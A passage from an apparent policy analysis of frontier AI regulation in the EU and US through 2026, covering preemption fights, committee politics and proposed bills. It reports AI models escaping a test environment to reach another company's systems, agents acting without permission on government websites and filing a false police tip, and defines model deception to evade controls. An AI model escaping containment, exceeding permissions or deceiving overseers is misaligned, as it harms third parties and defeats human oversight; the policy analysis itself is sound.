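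Officials noticed the gap before most of the public had heard of these models. In November 2021 the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, considered a text that would have kept general-purpose systems largely outside the act. In 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed covering them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later the governments agreed on a position that covered general-purpose systems if they might be used for high-risk purposes, but left the details for later.

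The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it could respond. In June 2023 it voted for separate duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its negotiators then had to agree a text with the governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

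The December 2023 compromise on the EU's AI Act set two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August.

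ChatGPT met several of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and officials learned what it could do at the same time as everyone else. But it did no obvious harm, and general-purpose models were already on the EU's agenda, where negotiators were arguing about them. After ChatGPT, negotiators could no longer postpone the issue, and this happened while a bill was already moving and one chamber had yet to vote. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the act passed, its critics would have needed a new proposal from the Commission, which is normally the only body that can propose EU laws.

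The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, without suspending the duties on frontier developers. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

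Those duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The code calls for outside evaluation, but lets a developer skip it if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if no suitable expert is available. Bengio had argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry said the code went further than the act.

| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act, final text | EU act and code, largest models |
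|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | As S.B. 53 | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | In the code, with exceptions |
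| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European threshold covers about fifteen models that the American one does not, according to CSIS. The EU also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But a California legislator proposed a shutdown requirement that EU lawmakers never seriously considered, so Europe's reputation for strictness doesn't reliably predict where the most demanding bill will come from.

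### Preemption as the opponents' change of venue

Companies and politicians who dislike state AI laws can fight them state by state or ask Congress to preempt them all. Because a single federal law can undo many defeats in the states, seeking preemption is a form of venue shopping by the side that wants fewer rules.

Suppose five states each have an independent one in five chance of passing a strict law on frontier AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If Congress also has a 30 percent chance of preempting all such laws, the chance that one passes and survives falls to about 47 percent. Real states copy each other, so their chances are not independent, but the example shows why opponents would spend heavily on one federal vote.

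The first large attempt to block state AI laws came in the 2025 budget bill. The version the House passed in May would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and a late deal to shorten the ban to five years collapsed before the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

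On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" laws, and asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave state child safety laws in place. The order cannot itself preempt state laws, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. Governor Hochul of New York still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, though the order may have strengthened the case for the act's milder text.

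Supporters of preemption fit the strict definition of venue shopping better than the safety advocates did. They had several venues available and moved to another after each defeat, from a budget bill to a defence bill and then to the White House, the courts and federal agencies. The executive order was the quickest of these to obtain but also the weakest, because it depends on judges agreeing with the administration and a later president can revoke it.

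In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations for a light national framework that would replace existing state AI laws and prevent new ones. By September, Cruz was negotiating a different bargain with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have overridden state laws but also let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A senator who had opposed a bare ban on state laws might well accept preemption in exchange for that federal power.

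Broad federal limits on state AI laws face opposition from both parties. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Republican leaders such as Steve Scalise favour such limits, while many Democrats and some Republicans who defend states' rights oppose them. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, credits Texas, Florida and Utah with leading the effort to hold AI companies accountable while Congress did little. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, on the left, worries that even a real federal framework would stop states from adding consumer protections.

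In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements and said it would also support state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem", LaCasse reports. When Newsom signed California's audit bills, he called for "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The remaining disagreement is largely about whether states should be allowed to set stricter requirements than federal law.

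### Does state variation burden developers?

Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argues that companies cannot survive under fifty different frameworks. Complying with many laws does cost money, and it is hardest for small companies because they have few lawyers. A firm selling hiring software in thirty states could face thirty definitions of a biased decision.

The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws. California and New York exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Where laws differ only in strictness, a company can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. For example, if a developer learns that its model has helped someone cause a serious power cut, the EU's code gives it two days to report. New York's law would give it three days once in effect in 2027, and California's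 gives it 15. One thorough report within two days could serve for all of them, with some changes to the forms.

Laws that contradict each other are a bigger problem. If one state required developers to keep users' conversations for investigators and another required them to delete the same records, developers could not comply with both. The frontier AI laws passed so far contain no obvious conflict like this, though CSIS warns that small differences over definitions have held up legislation before.

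Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, raised a better objection when he told NPR that "a creep of blue state laws" was becoming a national standard by default. If companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, California legislators are making policy for people in Ohio who never voted for them. That is a good reason for Congress to write a national law, but a much weaker reason to block state laws before it has done so. Kovacevich himself saw little effort going into federal standards in the summer of 2026.

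### Committee jurisdiction in Congress

Congress contains many venues, so moving an issue there does not settle who decides it. Each committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and the Senate normally refers a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in it. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Sponsors sometimes write a bill with a particular committee in mind.

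Frontier AI falls within the remit of several congressional committees. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee oversees the agency that defends civilian networks, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) says the committee advanced a bill on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The Judiciary, Armed Services and Intelligence committees also have claims. An interested chair can stretch a remit far, as Senator Hawley did in September 2026 when he opened an inquiry into OpenAI through a subcommittee on disaster management.

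Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, tried to work with this arrangement in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* describes a plan in which every committee would contribute rules for its own area. His group briefed senators and in May 2024 published a roadmap that left all legislation to the committees, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. No frontier safety law resulted. Dividing the work among committees spared Schumer a fight over jurisdiction but also meant that no chair would take the blame if nothing passed.

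A committee chair can single-handedly delay a bill by cancelling its markup. Stan reports that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

### The dispute over a Senate select committee

In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders to create a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. According to his office's release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, Gallego wanted the committee to have members and leaders from both parties, power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to produce legislative recommendations. It would cover issues including national security, jobs, children, elections and energy.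 Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on September 29, according to Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

The idea became more important after the November midterms, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January 3, 2027. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader and asked for a plan on AI regulation from the first day. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) proposes a select committee that would "complement" existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. He also presented it as a way to position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which is in tension with Gallego's insistence on a bipartisan body. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating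 how best to proceed.

House Democrats had been preparing a select committee of their own, led by Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. LaCasse reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, was open to it, but that Democrats on committees that already handle AI could be hard to win over. Those members may fear losing influence, and campaign donors often give to members whose committees oversee their industry. They can also reasonably argue that their staff know the agencies involved and that another committee would add another stage where a bill could be delayed.

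How serious that objection is depends on whether the new committee could send bills to the floor. Some select committees can, including the Senate Intelligence Committee, but many can only investigate and recommend. Gallego and Hickenlooper both seem to have the second kind in mind, so Commerce and the other committees would keep their power to stop a bill. The new committee could still be useful by questioning company heads under oath and giving senators a shared account of the risk, much as ControlAI, with fewer resources, tried to do for British MPs.

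It is also uncertain how much of the delay in Congress comes from disputes over jurisdiction. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, a summary of a *New York Times* report, Faisal (2026) blames competition between committees but also lists disagreements over mandatory testing and preemption. A select committee would not remove those disagreements.

The House tried this approach on climate change. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming under Ed Markey. John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce and a longtime defender of Detroit's carmakers, objected and made sure the new committee could not write legislation. It held dozens of hearings, but the emissions bill advanced only after House Democrats voted in November 2008 to replace Dingell with Henry Waxman, who wanted a stronger law. Waxman's committee approved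 the bill in May 2009 and the House passed it in June, but it died in the Senate.

If that precedent is a guide, the change of chairs in January 2027 may matter more than a new committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce and in line to replace Cruz. In October 2026 she published principles for an AI law, with federal testing as a central part, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). As chair, she could schedule a markup that Cruz had cancelled. A bill would still need 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove the state laws it might be modelled on.

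## What the AI incidents of 2026 did and did not produce

AI companies disclosed a series of alarming incidents in 2026, but Congress passed no frontier AI safety law. The year is a useful test of the theories of agenda setting because failed attempts to legislate are as easy to find as successes would have been. Democrats will take over the committees of Congress in January 2027.

| When in 2026 | Event | Harm | Official response | Binding on developers? |
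|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability | None at the time, but a clear potential for it | June 2 order inviting developers to submit models for review before release | No |
| July | OpenAI models leave a test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access to another company | First FRONTIER Act and a "kill switch" bill in the same month | No, neither passed |
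| July | More than 1,300 AI company employees ask for ways to pace automated AI development | None (a warning) | A House bill to monitor AI self-improvement | No, not passed |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and other staff warn of existential risk | None (warnings) | White House meeting with executives; two failed attempts to pass Senate bills | No |
| September and October | Developers disclose that AI agents acted without permission on public and government websites | Minimal, according to Anthropic | September 29 order and industry accord, with deadlines added in December | No, the accord is voluntary |
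| December | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their models found weaknesses in encryption | No immediate threat, according to the companies | The National Security Agency urges an immediate upgrade | No |

The events did not cause all of the responses shown beside them, since some of the bills were already being prepared. The government did use legal force against Anthropic in June, through export controls, but it already had those powers.

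### A demonstration that moved one legislator

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems first. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, as Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, explained in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

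Two days after the order, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the bill, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

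This is the clearest case in 2026 of an AI event changing what a legislator would support. Trahan's account fits the timing, though a politician who makes an unpopular concession has some reason to credit a dramatic event for it. The draft itself came out of long negotiations, but Mythos brought it a second sponsor.

### The July escape and the first FRONTIER Act

In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. That month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised and narrower bill. In the release from Trahan's office, a supporter said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

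The escape probably had little influence on the text, because the sponsors had been negotiating since the spring, but it did give them an example to cite.

The FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to publish risk frameworks, accept independent audits and report incidents. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the auditors (known as independent verification organisations) and write three sets of rules, each within 180 days. A developer would have had to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

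- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or theft of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that only one of the four requires anyone to have suffered harm. The bill therefore covers near misses too. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No AI incident disclosed in 2026 came close to that, so a law that required such harm would have collected no reports on them. The sponsors also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft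 to 72 hours.

Preemption of state law remained the main objection to the bill. Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, criticised it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for overriding state protections and for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

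The "kill switch" bill came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of powerful models to build in a way for a human to shut the models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on July 23.

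That month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, also signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. According to the office of George Whitesides, a California Democrat, a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was written in reply and would direct the government's AI testing centre to track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems. The bill would mainly help officials measure the pace of automated development, rather than control it as the signatories had wanted.

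### September

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Around the same time, several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. On September 15, the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that company leaders were also asking for regulation.

Developers also disclosed that AI agents had accessed websites and government systems without permission. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could damage the country's computer systems, according to Solender. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years and was "not sure everyone in Congress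 has been doing the same". He proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In July one of its models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's filters marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

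### The case against a law

In a September 14 post that Solender quotes, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He argued that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

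Trump's question about motives is fair. Large companies can gain from rules that their smaller rivals struggle to afford, and DuPont backed the ozone treaty partly because it would bind foreign competitors. That is a good reason to read the companies' proposals closely but not to dismiss the danger, especially when some of the warnings came from people who had left the companies. Trump was also partly right about existing powers, as the export controls in June showed, though those controls restrict who can use a model and do not require a developer to test it.

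House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's warnings were overstated and that the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters on September 15, but he said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China".

Most of the bills before Congress would have required testing, reporting or a way to shut a model down, and few resembled a moratorium. Such requirements can make companies less competitive by delaying releases, but the delay is a matter of weeks, and companies would not have to abandon the technology. Johnson did not address the problem that, under self-regulation, a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

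Congress also had little time, as the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, but he had already signalled that the House would not act before it left. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the tight timetable and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on September 15.

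*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that members of each party disagreed among themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" and wanted industry to write the first version of the rules, some of which Congress could then put into law.

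### Two attempts to pass a bill without a vote

No committee action was expected, so two senators tried unanimous consent. This procedure passes a bill at once unless a senator objects, so the bill avoids both the committee and the 60-vote threshold. Senators mostly use it for business that nobody opposes.

On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He had told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul said Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate the structure of any regulation, and that it would be "crazy" for the Senate to regulate a whole industry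 in a single day (Fox News, 2026, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*). Kennedy complained that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a stronger bill on September 29. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws, and warned against legislating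 "hastily or in a closed manner".

Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill. At about the same time, the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Both failures are weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted. If each of 100 senators independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a bill, the chance of no objection would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be 0.6 percent. A bill could therefore have the support of 95 senators and almost always fail. Paul and Cruz had a reasonable procedural point, since neither bill had gone through a committee. But Cruz chairs the committee that would normally have taken up Warner's bill, and he had cancelled an AI markup before the August recess.

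### The accord and its deadlines

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic, among others. Trump issued an executive order on AI that day, and he and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories wrote that each company was responsible for developing its technology safely, and that it might eventually "make sense" to turn the steps they had listed into law. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson praised the industry's principles but did not commit to any legislation.

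The accord contained four commitments but set no dates. On December 3, after meeting with an administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force, six companies accepted deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

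SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to these dates. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Amazon's founder attended the September lunch. The agreement does not specify when the auditors must finish or what they must examine, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, so parts of the list require little change from them. Hiring an outside auditor is a bigger step, because California and New York had both considered requiring outside evaluation and dropped the idea.

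The accord also places oversight with the task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trahan had argued in September for placing AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

### The bills open in December

No frontier AI safety bill had passed either chamber of Congress by early December, but the proposals had become stronger. The table compares the five most prominent. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had not released their proposal when talks stalled in September, so the entries for it rely on press reports.

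| Bill | Who tests models | Power to block a model | Effect on stronger state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Leaves them in place | Trahan (D) |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves them in place | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
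| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, through a licence before each release | Leaves them in place | Schiff (D) |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department programme | Bars release by developers that refuse to take part | No preemption | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Developers show on request that they took reasonable care | Yes, as reported in September | Would override state laws | Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) |

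Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three newest bills. It would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because models can do damage before customers have access, as the July escape showed. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

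The bills' start dates differ widely. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave regulators 180 days to write its main rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme. A short deadline is only useful if the agency can hire people who know how to test frontier models. The SAFE AI Act's longer delay may reflect how much more it requires the government to do.

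Preemption changed most over the year. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, and the July bill would still have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk. In December, all three of the newest bills left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". Obernolte co-led the July version but has not formally joined the revised bill, possibly because it lacks the preemption he had wanted from a Democratic partner. Trahan says they are still talking.

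### Whether these were focusing events

None of the year's events meets all five of Birkland's conditions. Mythos was a capability demonstration that revealed a possible harm to almost everyone, rather than one concentrated in a particular community. The July escape was sudden and rare and had an identifiable victim, but the victim was a technology company, not a town's voters. The website incidents did little damage, and the developers learned of them before the public did. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption findings first and withheld their methods, so officials had time to prepare a response before the public knew of the problem.

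Coxon's resignation and the warnings from other staff reached officials and the public at the same time. They caused no harm and revealed no new accident, but they came just before the busiest two weeks of the year for AI in Congress. The simplest explanation is that warnings and incidents reinforced each other. A senator could dismiss an engineer's fears as opinion, or a false police tip as a nuisance, but dismissing both in the same two weeks was harder. That explanation fits the research on accumulating events that DeLeo and colleagues cite. It also means nobody can say how much of the reaction was due to Coxon.

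Together, the September events raised AI risk on the agenda, as Birkland expected a focusing event to do. The president called the danger a hoax on September 14 and signed commitments about it 15 days later. Two senators took bills to the floor, and existing bills got new attention.

The events did less to settle what the problem was. Hawley and Blumenthal treated the incidents as a threat to the country's computer systems, Coxon's colleagues worried about extinction, and Schiff compared AI to social media companies that Congress had failed to regulate. Each description supports a somewhat different bill.

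### Which streams were ready

The problem stream was ready by mid-September, in that most leading figures in Congress accepted that something had gone wrong. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. Trump and Johnson disputed how serious the danger was but responded to it publicly within days.

The policy stream was only partly ready. Members of Congress had plenty of draft bills, but Everett and Gold quoted Cruz as saying of one, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and supporters had not united behind any other. By December the three newest bills shared a structure and differed mainly on who would test the models and whether federal standards would be binding.

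The politics stream was the furthest from ready, and a finished text would not have changed that. Kennedy's bill was complete and narrow, had a Republican sponsor, and left companies in control of the switch. Hawley and Blumenthal had a full text a year earlier. Even if Cruz and Klobuchar had agreed on every line by September 15, their bill would still have needed to pass the House and be signed by the president. The House was leaving for six weeks, its speaker saw no need for the bill, and the president was calling the danger a hoax.

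Because of the midterms, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, but they will need Republican votes to get to 60 in the Senate, and Tillis, one of the more sympathetic Republicans, is leaving. Hawley now openly supports mandatory testing before release. Trump's practice is also closer to the bills than his posts suggest, since the MONITOR Act would largely formalise it. He already expects to review models before release, so he has less to lose from a law requiring it, though he may still object to one that limits his discretion.

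### Relief from pressure, or a first draft

The accord could have weakened the case for a statute by giving Congress a reason to wait. Johnson used it that way within hours, describing the companies' internal and external reviews instead of any bill. The recombinant DNA guidelines of the 1970s had a similar effect.

But the accord did not cause the stall in September. Everett and Gold reported early on the morning of September 29, before the executives sat down to lunch, that the Senate talks were at a standstill. The accord also did not stop members from writing tougher bills over the next two months. This is weaker evidence of the accord's limited effect than it seems, because most of the sponsors were Democrats who had just won an election. The companies may also have had the election in mind. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported on October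 2 that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

The stronger argument is that the accord prepares the content of a law. Its signatories raised the possibility of codifying it. If the six companies meet their December deadlines, they will have outside auditors at work before Congress votes on the FRONTIER or MONITOR bills, both of which depend on such auditors. Legislators will then find it harder to argue that nobody can do the job. Voluntary guidelines prepared the content of the Chernobyl treaties in much the same way, although states made them binding only after the explosion.

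The White House accord can also set a low standard for later law. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and CSIS found that the state AI proposals that became law mostly stayed close to what developers were already doing. If the first audits are brief and friendly, a federal law may require nothing stricter. Even good audits would cover only the companies that signed the accord, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. Schiff wrote in September that legislation was needed to require independent monitors for every company.

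## Does frontier AI legislation have to wait for a disaster?

Some people who want strict rules for every AI developer think that only a disaster will bring them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called "a Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, because governments would then regulate. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell on the executive's reasoning, which was that governments would otherwise stay out until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell doesn't name the executive. The full argument for waiting has five premises:

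1. A strong law needs a level of attention that only a shock can bring.
2. AI risk is abstract and the opponents of regulation are concentrated, so ordinary politics won't supply that attention.
3. A suitable event will come before it is too late to act.
4. People will trace the event to AI.
5. The response will restrain dangerous AI.

Predicting that no strong law will pass without a disaster requires only the first two premises, but advising people to wait for one requires all five, because a disaster that comes too late, or that people blame on something else, would not help.

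### Whether a strong law needs a shock

California and New York passed frontier AI laws without a disaster, so the claim that legislation has to wait for one can hold only for strong laws, such as a law that lets a regulator block a model. Even for those, the claim looks doubtful, because California's legislature passed the much stricter S.B. 1047 in 2024 and only the governor's veto stopped it.

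Congress was also paying attention to AI in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A disaster might still help by making opponents afraid to block a bill, as the Exxon Valdez spill seems to have done. An election can also remove opponents. AI was rarely the main issue in the November midterms, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, yet the result could bring a federal standard.

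The idea that rules have to wait for a disaster is more convincing for international rules. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis. In their view, the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept outside access to its companies' model weights. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. The financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, hit all the major economies at once and led to new international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues call planning around a crisis "second-best" to agreeing on rules in advance.

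The paper's three detailed case studies are all crises, so they can't show that a crisis is necessary. It also mentions a 2016 agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which governments reached without a disaster. A national legislature doesn't need China's consent to regulate companies in its own country, though ministers may worry about losing business to countries with looser rules.

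### Abstract risks and concentrated opponents

The public seems able to imagine an AI system taking control of something important, even though no voter has seen it happen. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites a study in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. The bigger obstacle to legislation is that few people vote on the issue.

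A strict law could cost a handful of AI companies billions of dollars, while each voter would gain only a little safety, so the companies have much more reason to lobby than voters do. Drug makers and oil companies had the same incentive, and Congress still regulated them, though often on terms they could accept.

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who wrote *Warning Shots: A Theory*, thinks comparisons with drugs and oil are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for those disasters because their own lives were not clearly at risk. In his view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, so once they understand this they should take it as seriously as a possible war. He considers nuclear weapons the best comparison. Governments recognised how destructive these would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the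 Soviet Union said they wanted complete disarmament.

The nuclear example supports his point about awareness, but gives much less support to his point about restraint. The first governments to understand the weapon hurried to build it, and the disarmament talks failed. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who fears for their life may also fear a rival's AI and decide to build a better one first.

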